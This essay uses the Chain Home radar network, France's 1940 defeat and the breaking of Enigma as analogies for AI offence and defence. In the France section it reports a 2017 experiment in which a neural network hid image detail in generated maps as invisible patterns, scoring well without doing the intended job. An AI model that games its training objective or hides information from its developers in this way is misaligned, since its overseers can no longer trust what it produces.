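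The authorities had planned for deaths and panic, but they underestimated homelessness. The raids made about 2.25 million people homeless by June 1941, some 35 for every civilian killed. The War Office and the police had also discussed using 17,000 troops to control the crowds they expected to flee London. The expected panic did not occur, although The Psychologist notes that historians still disagree about how well morale held.

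The pessimism produced much of the evacuation and hospital planning that later saved lives. It also did harm, because fear of bombing weighed on the British government at Munich in 1938. Titmuss quotes Churchill's recollection that ministers had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler.

### From a radio test to Chain Home

In January 1935 the Air Ministry formed a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, a chemist and former military pilot, to look for better air defences. The RAF had previously let civilian scientists advise on equipment but not on operations or tactics. The committee's inquiries reached Robert Watson-Watt, a radio engineer, who considered whether a radio beam could serve as a "death ray". His colleague Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not. But Wilkins remembered that a 1932 Post Office report, which nobody had acted on for more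 than two years, had noted that passing aircraft disturbed radio signals.

Hugh Dowding, the air marshal responsible for research, wanted a demonstration before paying for more work. Lynch (2019), in *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System*, dates it to February 1935. Watson-Watt's team set up a receiver in a van near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry, in the English Midlands, while a bomber flew through the beam. The receiver picked up the signal both directly and reflected off the aircraft. As the bomber moved, the two signals alternately strengthened and weakened each other, so the trace on the screen rose and fell.

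This proved that an aircraft was present but didn't show where it was. To measure distance, the team sent out short pulses and timed the echoes. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so an echo from 70 miles away returns in about 0.75 milliseconds. By July 1935 the team could detect aircraft 40 miles away, and by September they could estimate height to within 1,000 feet. The government approved a chain of coastal stations that month and in December provided £60,000 for the first five.

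Watson-Watt called his approach "the cult of the imperfect". He used off-the-shelf parts where he could and built sets that were good enough rather than wait for better ones. The radar chain, Chain Home, had twenty working stations by September 1939 and eventually cost about £10 million. It reliably detected aircraft at 60 to 70 miles, roughly what the 1934 estimate had required. It missed aircraft below about 1,000 feet, so the RAF added a second set of stations, Chain Home Low, to cover much of that gap.

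Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, nearly delayed the project when he joined the committee and pressed for infrared detectors and aerial mines instead. Other members resigned in protest in 1936, and the Air Ministry re-formed the committee without him.

### Turning detections into interceptions

The RAF started working out how to use radar before it had a working station. In trials at Biggin Hill airfield in 1936, controllers on the ground directed fighters by radio towards approaching aircraft. Tizard told them to imagine a line between the fighter and the bomber, and to send the fighter off at the same angle to that line as the bomber's course. If both flew at the same speed they would meet at the top of an isosceles triangle, and a faster fighter would get there first. By the end of the year the RAF believed it could intercept 90 per cent of daylight raids that kept a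 constant height.

By 1940, radar operators telephoned the distance, bearing and estimated height of a raid to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, north-west of London. Staff there compared reports from neighbouring stations, removed duplicates and passed a single track to the operations rooms. Group commanders chose which squadrons to send, and controllers at the airfields guided the pilots towards the enemy by radio. The Chain Home radars pointed only out to sea, so volunteers of the Observer Corps followed the raiders inland by eye and ear. The Corps had 1,500 posts, according to the Royal Australian Air Force.

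Much of Britain's air-defence system predated radar. The World History Encyclopedia traces the idea of pooling air-defence resources to the First World War. By 1918 London already had observers, guns, searchlights, balloons and telephone lines to a central room where staff moved counters across a map. Radar detected raids from farther away and so gave more warning. Fighters could stay on the ground until a raid appeared, which removed the need for standing patrols. Germany also had good radar sets by 1939, but in 1940 it had no comparable system for directing its fighters with them.

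The RAF, which favoured bombers until 1937, also had to give fighters higher priority. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System* calls this "a colossal shift". Early warning would have been of little use without the fast new Hurricanes and Spitfires to intercept the bombers.

In the Battle of Britain, from July to October 1940, Germany lost almost 2,000 aircraft and the RAF about 1,500. Baldwin was literally right that bombers would get through, and many did, but an air force has to come back day after day. If defenders shoot down one bomber in twenty on each raid, 95 per cent get through every time, yet after twenty raids little more than a third of the original force is left. Lynch thinks Germany might have failed even without the Chain Home radar network, though Britain would probably have lost more fighters on the ground and suffered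 heavier bombing.

### Night raids, foil strips and rockets

The system failed at night because a pilot had to come within a few hundred yards to see a bomber in the dark, and Chain Home could not guide him that close. When about 450 bombers attacked Coventry on 14 November 1940, the defenders shot down one. Pilots needed a small radar set in the fighter and a more precise one on the ground, but the RAF had few of either until early 1941. Night-fighter crews claimed to have shot down nearly 100 bombers that May, but by then the raids had killed more than 40,000 people. The bombing eased mainly because Germany moved its aircraft east to invade the Soviet Union.

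Radar was easy to jam. In July 1943 British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped bundles of foil strips, each about half as long as the wavelength of the main German gun-laying and fighter-control radar. The strips returned strong echoes and filled the screens with false targets. The RAF lost 12 of roughly 790 bombers on the first night, or 1.5 per cent, compared with the usual 4 or 5 per cent. Both sides had known of the trick for over a year but held it back, each fearing that the other would copy it. German controllers then began broadcasting the bombers' general position instead of tying each fighter to one radar station, and their night fighters received a new radar that the foil did not affect. On 30 March 1944 the RAF lost 95 of about 795 bombers sent to Nuremberg, or 12 per cent.

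No fighter or gun could stop the V-2 rocket, which climbed to around 50 miles, came down at more than twice the speed of sound and took about five minutes from launch to impact. But the V-1 flying bomb was slower and flew straight and level, and by late August 1944 British guns and fighters were destroying most of those that came over. The first V-2 landed on 8 September. Titmuss counts 1,054 on British soil in seven months, 518 of them in the London region. The attack ended only when Allied troops overran the launch areas in the Netherlands.

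The rockets killed about 2,700 people in Britain but had little effect on the war. Each carried roughly a ton of explosive, so all 1,054 delivered less than the 1,184 tons the Germans claimed to have dropped on London in one night in April 1941. A weapon that nobody can intercept isn't decisive if each hit does limited damage and the attacker can manage only a few hits a day. Far more destructive warheads would have justified Baldwin's fear.

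### The case as a test of pessimism about AI

Most writers who connect this history with AI do so briefly, often to recommend something. Cyber & Specialist Operations Command's *80 years on from the Battle of Britain* (2020), a British military blog post, compares adopting AI with building Chain Home. C4ISRNET's *What early air warfare can tell us about protecting cloud workloads* compares radar with AI that spots network intrusions. Both assume that AI will help the defender, which is the point in dispute. Cortes does not mention AI, but he advises governments facing new technology to involve scientists in strategy and tactics, as the RAF did. The advice seems sensible, though Lindemann's example suggests that involving scientists does not guarantee good decisions.

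Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) make more searching use of the case in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*. They examine the *offence–defence balance*, meaning the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to defend. They complain that scholars and officials tend to assume that new technologies, including AI, favour the attacker, and rarely check. Forecasters imagine the next generation of a weapon but assume that defences will stay the same. Calcara and colleagues worked through the radar engineering and found that large armed drones had no general advantage against the best current air defences. They left out small drones, so their result covers only part of the question. The Stimson Center's *Airpower is inherently offensive*, which disputes the assumption in its title, argues that air warfare has mostly favoured defenders since radar arrived.

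The British case refutes the common argument that because nobody can defend against a capability today, nobody will be able to in five years. Baldwin's experts knew of no defence against the bomber in 1932, but a Post Office report that year already contained the clue to one. This doesn't mean that a defence will always be found. Britain had almost eight years between Baldwin's speech and the Battle of Britain. It was also lucky that a large metal aircraft reflects radio waves however fast or high it flies, so stations designed in 1935 still worked against the bombers of 1940. Successive AI systems may have no similarly dependable feature for defenders to detect.

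## The fall of France in 1940

Britain in the 1930s expected its air defences to fail, but they held by day. France made the opposite mistake when it expected to stop a German invasion, as it had in the First World War. Germany defeated it in six weeks, between 10 May and 22 June 1940, although most observers had ranked the French army as the strongest in western Europe. The Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France had built along its German border, became the standard symbol of an expensive defence against the wrong threat. Commentators now use it to argue both for and against relying on military AI.

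### The plan and the breakthrough

France had about half Germany's population, and the First World War had devastated its industrial north-east. It therefore wanted to save troops on one part of the frontier and concentrate them on another. Forts begun in 1929 and named after the war minister André Maginot ran from the Swiss border to the area where France, Luxembourg and Belgium meet. Weaker troops could hold them. An invader would have to come through Belgium instead, where the best French divisions would meet him with British help. But Belgium had declared itself neutral in 1936 and did not let French and British troops in until the morning of the attack.

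Germany first planned to send its main force through central Belgium, roughly as France expected. In January 1940, papers describing the plan fell into Belgian hands. Partly for that reason, the Germans moved their main effort south to the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills and narrow roads, and left a weaker force to draw the Allies into Belgium. But the captured papers made General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander, even more certain that the attack would come through central Belgium.

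Gamelin also extended the planned advance as far as Breda in the Netherlands, which used up his reserve. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?*, by the French officer Louis-Guilhem Larchet, the reserve troops had been at Mourmelon, about 100 kilometres from Sedan, the town on the river Meuse where the Germans broke through.

French commanders knew that an army could cross the Ardennes. They expected it to move slowly and then have to wait a week or more for heavy artillery before it could force a crossing of the Meuse, which would give France time to send reinforcements. Yet in a French map exercise of 1938, General Prételat had calculated that German forces could reach the river in 60 hours, and in May 1940 they reached it in about 57.

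Five German armoured divisions headed for the Meuse at and near Sedan, with two more to their north. French airmen reported long columns of vehicles in the hills, but headquarters kept treating Belgium as the main front. On 13 May, after hours of bombing, German infantry crossed the river in rubber boats. They attacked near the boundary between two French armies, where many of the defenders were older reservists with little training.

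The French had tanks close enough to counter-attack on the evening of 13 May, but they did not attack until the next morning. By then the Germans had built a bridge and were bringing their own tanks over. A French armoured division arrived later that day, but its corps commander spread it along some 20 kilometres of front to block roads, so it never attacked as a whole. On 15 May Paul Reynaud, the prime minister, told Winston Churchill that the battle was lost. German tanks reached the Channel coast on 20 May and cut off the armies in Belgium.

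### Tanks and aircraft

No new weapon explains the breakthrough at Sedan. *The Forgotten of 1940* (2026), by the historian Alex Churchill, repeats a 1956 count that gave France 3,000 tanks and Germany 2,700, with similar numbers of guns and aircraft. Other counts differ, mostly over which old or light vehicles to include, but few give Germany more tanks than France and its allies together.

| | France | Germany |
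|---|---|---|
| Tanks | About 3,000 | About 2,700 |
| Armoured formations | Three light mechanised divisions, three slower armoured divisions and a fourth still forming | Ten armoured divisions |
| Armour and guns | The best tanks, the SOMUA and the B1, had thicker armour than any German model | Many light tanks, some armed only with machine guns |
| Control in battle | Many tanks without radios; often one man to command, load and fire | Radios in most tanks; three men in the turrets of the larger models |
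| Aircraft | Similar totals on paper, but far fewer ready at the front | More aircraft ready, and massed over the Meuse on 13 May |

Larchet rates the French SOMUA tank above German tanks in both mobility and penetration. He also disputes that France had missed mechanised warfare, since only Germany and the Soviet Union had armoured formations as large as the French cavalry corps. That corps fought around Hannut in Belgium from 12 May and held up two German armoured divisions. French infantry and artillery then stopped the same divisions at Gembloux.

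The aircraft figures are the least reliable part of the comparison. The Allies had roughly as many aircraft as Germany only if the count includes French aircraft in depots and training units and British aircraft kept in Britain. Germany had a large advantage in the air over Sedan, where it mattered.

Armies with equal numbers of tanks could still differ in strength. Historia.ro's *Victimă a „războiului fulger"?* follows the British writer Basil Liddell Hart in stressing that German armoured divisions could operate independently of the infantry, while the French army saw tanks mainly as support for foot soldiers. France was also short of tank radios, and a tank without one tends to keep to its original plan instead of changing direction when its commander learns something new. Radios were a familiar technology by 1940, so the shortage reflects what the French army expected tanks to do. In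 the terms used earlier, this was mainly a doctrinal surprise. The German approach was not much of a secret either, because Germany had used tanks and aircraft together in Poland eight months before.

### One defeat, opposite lessons

*Overmatched*, a New York Times editorial published on 8 December 2025, argues that the Pentagon buys costly, vulnerable weapons while its opponents field cheap ones. Its main example is the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, which cost about $13 billion and might face some of China's roughly 600 hypersonic missiles. It says the French army of 1940, "stuck behind its defensive Maginot Line", suffered for refusing to drop old concepts and adopt new weapons. Fair Observer's *The US and Its Incoming War With China* (2025), which quotes the editorial at length, agrees, but wrongly adds that the French built a trench system covering most of their country.

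*The Digital Maginot Line*, an article that the American army intelligence officer Michael Ferguson wrote for a Pentagon journal around 2019, uses the same fortifications to make nearly the opposite point. Ferguson fears that autonomous weapons and AI will themselves become the new Maginot Line. In his view, they lead soldiers and voters to expect a clean war at a safe distance, without great sacrifices, much as the forts led the French public to expect one. When an enemy then does something unforeseen, the armed forces will have to relearn how to fight in the middle of a war.

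Ferguson supports this with a 2017 experiment in which engineers from Google and Stanford University trained a neural network to turn aerial photographs into street maps and then rebuild the photographs from the maps. The network encoded the missing details in the maps as faint patterns that people could not see. Ferguson calls this deceiving its creators, though it can be described more plainly as an effective way to produce the accurate reconstructions that the training rewarded. Either way, the system scored well without doing the job the engineers had in mind, which is a fair reason for caution. But the experiment has little to do with 1940, and Ferguson bases his broader claim that such weapons cannot decide a war on his theory of war rather than on evidence from France.

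*Don't make Marshal Foch's mistake on AI* (Rand, 2026), a letter in the Guardian, applies the case to AI in general. It draws on *Strange Defeat*, the account of the collapse by Marc Bloch, a leading French historian who served in the campaign. Rand thinks today's leaders, like the French general staff, cannot imagine how far a half-comic technology will develop. He cites Bloch's comparison of 1940 to a colonial war in which the French, for once, had the bows and arrows, and wonders how humanity's sticks and stones will fare against an unchecked AI.

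The French army had 3,000 tanks, so the comparison to bows and arrows is plainly wrong as a description of equipment. It makes more sense as a comment on pace, because Bloch had watched an army organised for one speed of warfare meet another that moved several times faster. Rand's warning about AI concerns a gap in capability, for which the conquests of Mexico and Peru would be a closer analogy, whatever their other weaknesses.

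### Did Foch dismiss aircraft?

Rand's title refers to a remark attributed to Ferdinand Foch, who commanded the Allied armies in France in 1918. According to Rand, Bloch reports that Foch once dismissed aircraft as a hobbyist's toy of no military interest. The remark often appears in collections of failed predictions, with varying wording and dates from about 1904 to 1911, usually without a source. Bloch was writing some thirty years after Foch supposedly made it. His account shows that the story was circulating by 1940, but not that it is true, so the remark is best treated as unverified.

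Even if Foch did say it, the remark would explain little about 1940. Aircraft before 1911 could barely carry a passenger, so a low opinion of them was reasonable. An article on Foch in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, includes him among the commanders who revised their methods during the First World War. If he did make the remark, he had apparently changed his mind by 1918, when he was directing offensives supported by thousands of aircraft. He died in 1929, and Larchet describes how French planning came to follow his rival Philippe Pétain, who favoured firepower and defence.

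### In defence of the forts

The historian Alan Allport replied to the New York Times editorial in Foreign Policy ten days after it appeared. In *U.S. Strategists Keep Getting France's Defeat Wrong* (2025), he summarises the editorial as saying that America has "a Maginot Line problem", a phrase people have since attributed to the editorial itself. He objects that the picture of a complacent French army sheltering behind a wall has little to do with what happened.

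The Maxwell School's *Allport Article on Persistent Myths about France's Maginot Line Published in Foreign Policy* (2025) quotes Allport as saying that nobody expected the line's forts to defeat Germany on their own. They were meant to push the fighting into Belgium, and they did. German troops never took the line by frontal assault, and some garrisons held out until early July, after the armistice. The forts also cost much less than modernising the French battle fleet, which in Allport's view contributed nothing to the country's defence. Larchet, however, credits the navy with fighting hard during the evacuation of Dunkirk.

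Allport is right about the forts, and many others agree, including Kevin Passmore, a historian at Cardiff University. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Passmore's new history, the Maginot Line fought much better than people believe and was not in the wrong place. Its bad reputation is partly political. The leaders of the regime that took over after the defeat never blamed the line, but supporters of Charles de Gaulle, who had argued for mobile armour before the war, linked it to defeatism. In an article excerpted on QOSHE, Passmore observes that people use the myth to discredit policies as varied as a wall on the Mexican border and the US Army's response to AI-powered weapons.

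A more serious complaint about the line is that it took resources from tank and motorised units. Historia.ro's *Churchill* reports that the historian Robert Forczyk and the German tank general Heinz Guderian both thought so. Ferguson puts the cost at seven billion francs by 1935. But France had enough tanks, and a few hundred more probably would not have helped if commanders had used them in the same way.

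The case also matters to European governments that are fortifying their borders with Russia. Sam Rosenberg, an American army strategist who has worked on one of these projects, defends them in War on the Rocks' *Europe's New Lines of Defense Are Not Maginot 2.0* (2025). He argues that the Maginot Line's forts did their job, but that the mobile army advanced into a trap in Belgium and its command was too rigid to pull it back. He wants NATO's new barriers to combine ditches and bunkers with sensors, drones and a faster chain of command, so that machines absorb the first attack and troops stay in reserve for a counter-attack.

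This is a sound reading of 1940, but Rosenberg contradicts it at the end of his article, where he writes that the Maginot Line failed because it was static. By his own account, it did not fail. His proposal to keep a mobile reserve fits the French experience best. The faster chain of command will depend on whether officers are allowed to act on what the sensors show, and buying sensors does not give them that authority.

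### Bloch, May and what the command could not do

Bloch was the oldest reserve officer in the French army and handled fuel supplies on the staff of one of the armies sent into Belgium. He wrote *Strange Defeat* in the summer of 1940 and later joined the Resistance. A German firing squad shot him in 1944, two years before the book came out. He put the immediate blame on the high command, especially its thinking. Officers planned withdrawals at the pace of the previous war, choosing new lines so close behind the old ones that German troops could reach them first. When the enemy appeared somewhere unexpected, the staff seemed to feel that the rules had been broken.

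In a 2001 review in The New York Review of Books, the historian Tony Judt lists the practical failings that Bloch and others recorded. The high command could not delegate, organise transport, maintain communications or even keep track of its arms depots. French officers waited for orders, while German officers could seize an opportunity without asking. Gamelin had no radio link to his commanders at the front. The American Spectator's *Is America Becoming France of 1940?* adds that French doctrine left no initiative to anyone below the level of an army, a formation of perhaps 100,000 men or more.

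Bloch is a valuable witness because he saw much of this himself. But he wrote within weeks of the defeat, from the viewpoint of one headquarters in the north, and knew little of how close the Germans thought they had come to failing. He also blames politicians, teachers, trade unions and the middle class as well as the generals, and that wider part of his explanation is much harder to test.

*Strange Victory* (2000), the book that Judt was reviewing, tries to correct this. In it, the historian Ernest May, who co-wrote the advice on analogies described earlier, treats Germany's success as what needs explaining. Hitler's generals doubted that they could beat France. If Germany had attacked in late 1939, as Hitler first wanted, its best divisions would have met the best French ones in Belgium, where France would have had a reasonable chance. May thinks France lost because of a few avoidable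 errors, and he denies that the country was too demoralised to fight.

May's best evidence concerns intelligence. French agencies collected plenty of reports but had no staff assigned to sort them, compare them and pass them on to planners. The German army had such a staff, which correctly judged that Gamelin would rush into Belgium. French commanders discounted signs of an attack through the Ardennes. The reports were also poor in quality. One from October 1939 predicted that communists would replace Hitler in the spring.

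Judt accepts May's account of French intelligence but not his conclusion that France could easily have won. May points to Hannut as proof that French tanks could beat German ones. Judt answers that the Germans there had mostly small, weak tanks, and that a French success would have left everything else unchanged, including France's lack of a reserve and its slow chain of command. A French victory would have needed a long series of changes, all in France's favour. Judt also finds May inconsistent for taking German generals' doubts at face value but treating French generals' doubts as a way of asking for money.

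Judt's strongest argument is a comparison with the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. France had a better rifle than Prussia, but had not trained its soldiers to use it and left thousands of rifles in forgotten depots. French generals misread railway timetables, lacked intelligence and could not coordinate, and the Prussians surrounded a French army at Sedan. The army failed in similar ways in 1870 and 1940 with quite different weapons, which suggests that the trouble lay in how it worked.

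This comparison omits 1914, when France also began badly but General Joffre moved troops by rail from his right wing to his left and stopped the Germans on the Marne. He had time because the Germans were advancing on foot while his reserves came by train. In 1940 the Germans had motor vehicles and radios, while many French orders still travelled by motorcycle. A command as slow as France's in 1940 might have survived against a slower enemy.

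The Allied plan deserves more blame than it usually receives. In *Trying Not to Lose It*, Shuster (2023) complains that military studies of 1940 dwell on grand strategy or fighting in the field and neglect Allied planning, which he thinks set Gamelin's forces up to fail. Considering the plan also helps to settle the dispute between May and Judt. Chance had a lot to do with where the Germans attacked, but much less to do with France's inability to recover, because Gamelin had sent his reserve to Belgium before he knew where the attack would come.

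### The lesson that survives for AI

The New York Times was right that leaders trained in one set of assumptions often fail to revise them, and Bloch would have agreed. France's defeat supports the newspaper's advice about adopting new weapons much less, because the French army had modern tanks, including some of the best in the world. By analogy, an armed force or government department could buy the latest AI models and still respond too slowly if every warning has to pass through several offices before anyone may act on it.

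Whether a defender responds quickly enough depends on how fast the attacker moves. The local French counter-attack at Sedan took about twelve hours to organise, which would have been quick enough in most battles of 1916. If AI shortens the time an opponent needs to find and exploit a weakness, a defender's procedures can become inadequate even if they work as well as before.

Gamelin's plan also depended on the Germans being slow in the Ardennes, and he kept nothing in reserve in case they were not. The 1938 exercise shows that someone in the army had worked out the danger, so the French did not quite lack imagination. Planners who depend on AI, or who are defending against it, can ask which single assumption would ruin their plan if it proved false, whether anyone has already produced evidence against it, and what they would have left if it failed. Ferguson's warning is most useful when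 framed as these questions, because they apply equally to a force that trusts AI too much and to one that assumes its enemies will not have any.

The case is weak evidence on whether a much more capable AI could overwhelm a competent defender, since the two sides in 1940 were close to equal in equipment. It does show that an army in France's position can learn. By early June, French troops south of the Somme were holding villages and woods in depth and letting German tanks pass so that they could fight the infantry behind them. These tactics caused heavy German losses in places. The French had worked them out in under four weeks, but they had lost their best divisions in the first three and were now outnumbered nearly two to one.

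## The breaking of the Enigma cipher, 1932–1945

The German armoured columns that defeated France in 1940 depended on radio, which anyone with a receiver could hear. The Germans encrypted important messages with a machine called Enigma, which their cryptographers trusted because it had far too many settings for an enemy to search. But Polish mathematicians had been reading Enigma messages since the winter of 1932–33, and British and American codebreakers read large numbers of them during the war. The German experts had relied on a calculation that led them to overestimate their defence, whereas British experts in 1932 had used one to underestimate defences against the bomber.

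### The machine and its settings

Enigma looked like a typewriter with a panel of lamps. When a clerk pressed a key, current passed through a plugboard, which swapped letters in pairs, and then through three rotors, each wired to replace every letter with another. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors by a different route, then through the plugboard again to light the lamp for the enciphered letter. The right-hand rotor moved one step with each key press, so pressing the same key again usually lit a different lamp. A clerk with an identical machine, set the same way, could type in the cipher text and read the original.

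The daily settings had three main parts. Clerks picked three rotors from a set of five and put them in order, which gave 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possibilities. Each rotor could start in any of 26 positions, which gave 26³ = 17,576. Ten cables on the plugboard joined twenty of the 26 letters in pairs, and the number of ways to do this is

26! ÷ (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) = 150,738,274,937,250.

The divisions remove differences that have no effect: the order of the six unplugged letters, the order of the cables, and which end of a cable goes in which socket. Multiplying the three parts gives about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. A device testing a billion settings every second would need about 5,000 years to try them all.

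In *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, a US National Security Agency booklet, Miller (2019) gets a larger total of about 10²³ because he also counts 676 positions of the adjustable rings on the rotors. He quotes a German cryptographer who judged the cipher "virtually incapable of solution" if the keys were distributed correctly.

### Why the number misled

The calculation measures the work of trying every setting, which no competent codebreaker would do. A simple cipher that always replaces each letter with the same other letter has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, which is more than Enigma had. People still solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles, because they can work out a few letters at a time. Most of Enigma's possible settings came from the plugboard, which swapped letters in a fixed way, much like a simple cipher. Without the plugboard, only 60 × 17,576 settings remain, or about a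 million.

The first break came through a mistake in German procedure. Clerks chose a three-letter starting position for each message and enciphered it twice at the beginning, in case of poor reception. The first and fourth letters of every message therefore stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. Marian Rejewski, one of three mathematicians hired by Polish intelligence in 1932, used this pattern and documents from a German spy to work out the wiring of the rotors. Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, note that Rejewski spotted the weakness within a few months, while the Germans missed it for nearly a decade. The Poles built machines to speed up the codebreaking and shared their results with Britain and France in July 1939.

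In 1940 Germany stopped enciphering the starting position twice, so the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, relied more on guesses at part of a message, which they called cribs. Weather reports and formal titles made good cribs. The reflector prevented any letter from enciphering to itself, so a codebreaker could slide a 20-letter phrase along the cipher text and reject any position where a letter in the phrase lined up with the same letter in the cipher text. At a wrong position, the chance that none of the 20 letters matches is (25/26)²⁰, or about 46 per cent, so this check eliminated about 54 per cent of the wrong positions.

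The codebreakers then used the bombe, an electromechanical machine that Alan Turing designed and Gordon Welchman improved. Suppose the crib implied that A became T at one point in the message, T became E at another, and E became A at a third. The bombe started from one rotor order and position and tested whether the plugboard could join A to, say, B. The known rotor wiring fixed the partner of T, then the partner of E, and finally the partner of A again. If that last step gave G instead of B, the plugboard could not have joined A to B at that rotor setting. The bombe tested all 26 possible partners together and moved to the next rotor position if every one led to a contradiction. Clerks checked the few positions that remained.

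In this way the codebreakers avoided searching the plugboard's 150 trillion combinations. A bombe took about 15 minutes to test one rotor order, so a handful of bombes could cover all sixty orders in a few hours.

German users made Enigma easier to break. Some clerks chose predictable starting positions, such as the first three letters in a row of the keyboard. The historian Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence*, describes how poorly coordinated branches of the armed forces sent the same message word for word in several ciphers, so that breaking one gave codebreakers a long crib for the others. Success varied greatly with how carefully each service worked. In mid-November 1944 Bletchley Park was breaking 77 per cent of German air force traffic but only 18 per cent of the army's.

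### The reviews that cleared Enigma

Admiral Karl Dönitz directed his submarines, the U-boats, by radio and worried about doing so. In May 1941 British sailors captured an Enigma machine and papers from U-110, and by October Bletchley Park was reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after transmission. Convoys began to steer around his patrol lines. In September Dönitz asked the naval staff whether the enemy had broken the cipher, and they reported on 24 October. A Naval Submarine League digest of a 1985 article by the historian Timothy Mulligan sets out their reasoning.

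| Evidence in 1941 | The naval staff's explanation |
|---|---|
| A British message of 6 September described U-boats on their way to the South Atlantic | The boats had used their radios off Spain, and one had sunk a tanker |
| A British submarine turned up at a remote refuelling point in the Cape Verde Islands | A real trap would have involved more than one submarine, so it was probably checking likely anchorages |
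| The British captured a supply ship and a submarine, U-570 | The crews had had time to destroy the most important codebooks |
| British shipping orders seemed to reflect U-boat patrol positions | Sightings, radio direction-finding and good staff work could explain them, or perhaps a traitor |

Each explanation was reasonable on its own. But the investigators examined the incidents one at a time and looked for the most likely cause other than a broken cipher, and they could always find one. They gave too little weight to how unlikely it was that so many separate causes would keep producing the same result. That October, for example, all fifteen Allied convoys avoided the patrol lines.

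The British had also arranged some of the evidence that made those other causes look plausible to the German staff. According to Ratcliff, commanders could act on Enigma intelligence only if they had a second source, such as a prisoner's statement or a direction-finding fix, to serve as a cover story.

German naval staff again judged the cipher secure in February 1943. That August, German military intelligence passed on a report from a Swiss-American in the US Navy Department that the Allies were reading all orders to U-boats. According to the blog post *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department* (2014), the navy's security staff replied that continuous reading was out of the question. They suspected that the enemy had captured a list of settings, and told crews to alter the daily settings using a secret keyword. This made a stolen list somewhat harder to use, but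 it did not hinder the bombe, which could find the altered settings as easily as the original ones.

Germany did have suspicions about Enigma's security, contrary to the common story. *Der Fall WICHER*, Meyer's once-secret article for the National Security Agency, shows that German cryptanalysts found decrypted Enigma messages among captured Polish papers in 1939. They tightened the procedure for starting positions and increased the number of plugboard cables from six to ten. But they doubted that the Poles could have exploited the old weakness, because that would have required either a special machine, which the Poles had in fact built, or a very long punched-card operation. The army officer who held the papers was on bad terms with the head of cryptanalysis at the armed forces' high command and never let him see them.

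From 1943 the Germans restricted what units could send by Enigma and spread their traffic over more keys. Meyer thinks they behaved as if they knew the Allies were reading their traffic. This is compatible with Ratcliff's account of misplaced confidence, because the precautions were mostly against theft and treason. The navy still trusted the machine when it distrusted the people who handled the keys.

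A direct test could have settled whether Enigma was secure, but the German navy did not try one until July 1944, when it asked Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein to try to break its own cipher. He knew nothing about Enigma and began with a staff of twelve. Within six months he had found a method that needed a crib of only 25 letters, according to Weierud and Zabell, though Meyer gives the figure as 50. The navy gave him a medal and ordered changes to the rotors, but the changes came too late to matter.

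Weierud and Zabell argue convincingly that Germany had the talent to do this earlier. Some of its best mathematicians worked on ciphers, but the army never let them study its own radio traffic, so they did not see how clerks used the machine. In 1942 the mathematicians warned that all the army's hand ciphers were solvable. The signals staff answered that Germany had won all its battles using those ciphers. After the war one army cryptanalyst, Otto Buggisch, listed five weaknesses in Enigma for his interrogators. American analysts thought that correcting any one of them might have stopped the Allies from breaking the machine's cipher.

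### Ten months of darkness in the Atlantic

The navy did make one effective change on 1 February 1942, when it gave the Atlantic U-boats an Enigma with a fourth rotor. The new rotor stayed still during a message but could start in any of 26 positions, so the existing bombes would have needed 26 times as long. Naval clerks also chose their three moving rotors from eight, which gave 336 possible orders instead of the 60 possible with five. Bletchley Park could read almost none of this traffic until mid-December, a gap of about ten months, though Ratcliff counts nine.

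U-boats sank more shipping in 1942 than in any other year. The fourth rotor explains only part of this, because many of the ships they sank were sailing alone off the American coast, where knowing the U-boats' orders would have helped less than organising convoys.

The Allies recovered by capturing a codebook and exploiting a German shortcut. In October 1942 British sailors, two of whom drowned, took a weather codebook from the sinking U-559. It provided cribs for the U-boats' weather reports. According to the Crypto Museum, the new machine worked exactly like the old one when its fourth rotor was in one position, and U-boats used that position for these reports. The old bombes could therefore find the other settings, and codebreakers then had only 26 positions of the fourth rotor to try for the rest of the day's messages. American four-rotor bombes made the work much quicker and more reliable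 during 1943.

The Allies' adaptation time was ten months, which the German navy gained with a fairly small change. The navy made that change without having recognised the threat. The 1941 review had declared the cipher safe, but the capture of U-570 made the staff keener to introduce a new one. More changes could have gained more time. Meyer describes an improved rotor with adjustable notches that was ready for production in February 1943. Officials delayed a decision because they still considered Enigma secure, and 12,000 of the rotors were nearing completion when the war ended.

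### The Allies' own broken cipher

The Allies also trusted a cipher for too long. Britain, the United States and Canada used Naval Cipher No. 3 for Atlantic convoys, and German naval codebreakers read much of it from early 1942. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, says decrypts gave the Germans the locations of up to 60 per cent of North Atlantic convoys between 1940 and 1943. A US Navy history, in its chapter *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, dates proof of the compromise to May 1943 and the cipher's replacement to 10 June, and discusses the delay as a failing.

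Reading Enigma helped the Allies find the leak, because orders to U-boats contained details that could only have come from Allied messages. German investigators had no such evidence because they could not break the machines that protected the most secret Allied traffic. Better organisation also helped the Allies, who had teams whose job was to attack their own side's ciphers years before Frowein received his assignment. Even so, the writer Dermot Turing asks, in a book reviewed by StrategyPage, why both sides put far more resources into reading enemy messages than into protecting their own.

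### Bletchley Park as a model for AI

In his essay *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*, the defence analyst Laird (2026) presents wartime codebreaking as an early example of machines competing with machines. He says each side's changes forced the other to adapt, and concludes that governments should not treat any lead in AI as stable. He also argues that the Allies succeeded because they combined machines with analysts, engineers and thousands of clerks, and that AI will likewise depend on the organisation around it. He warns against believing that a single secret capability can win a war. Laird is more cautious than the historian David Kahn, whom Miller quotes as concluding that the decrypts saved two years of fighting, though nobody can check that estimate.

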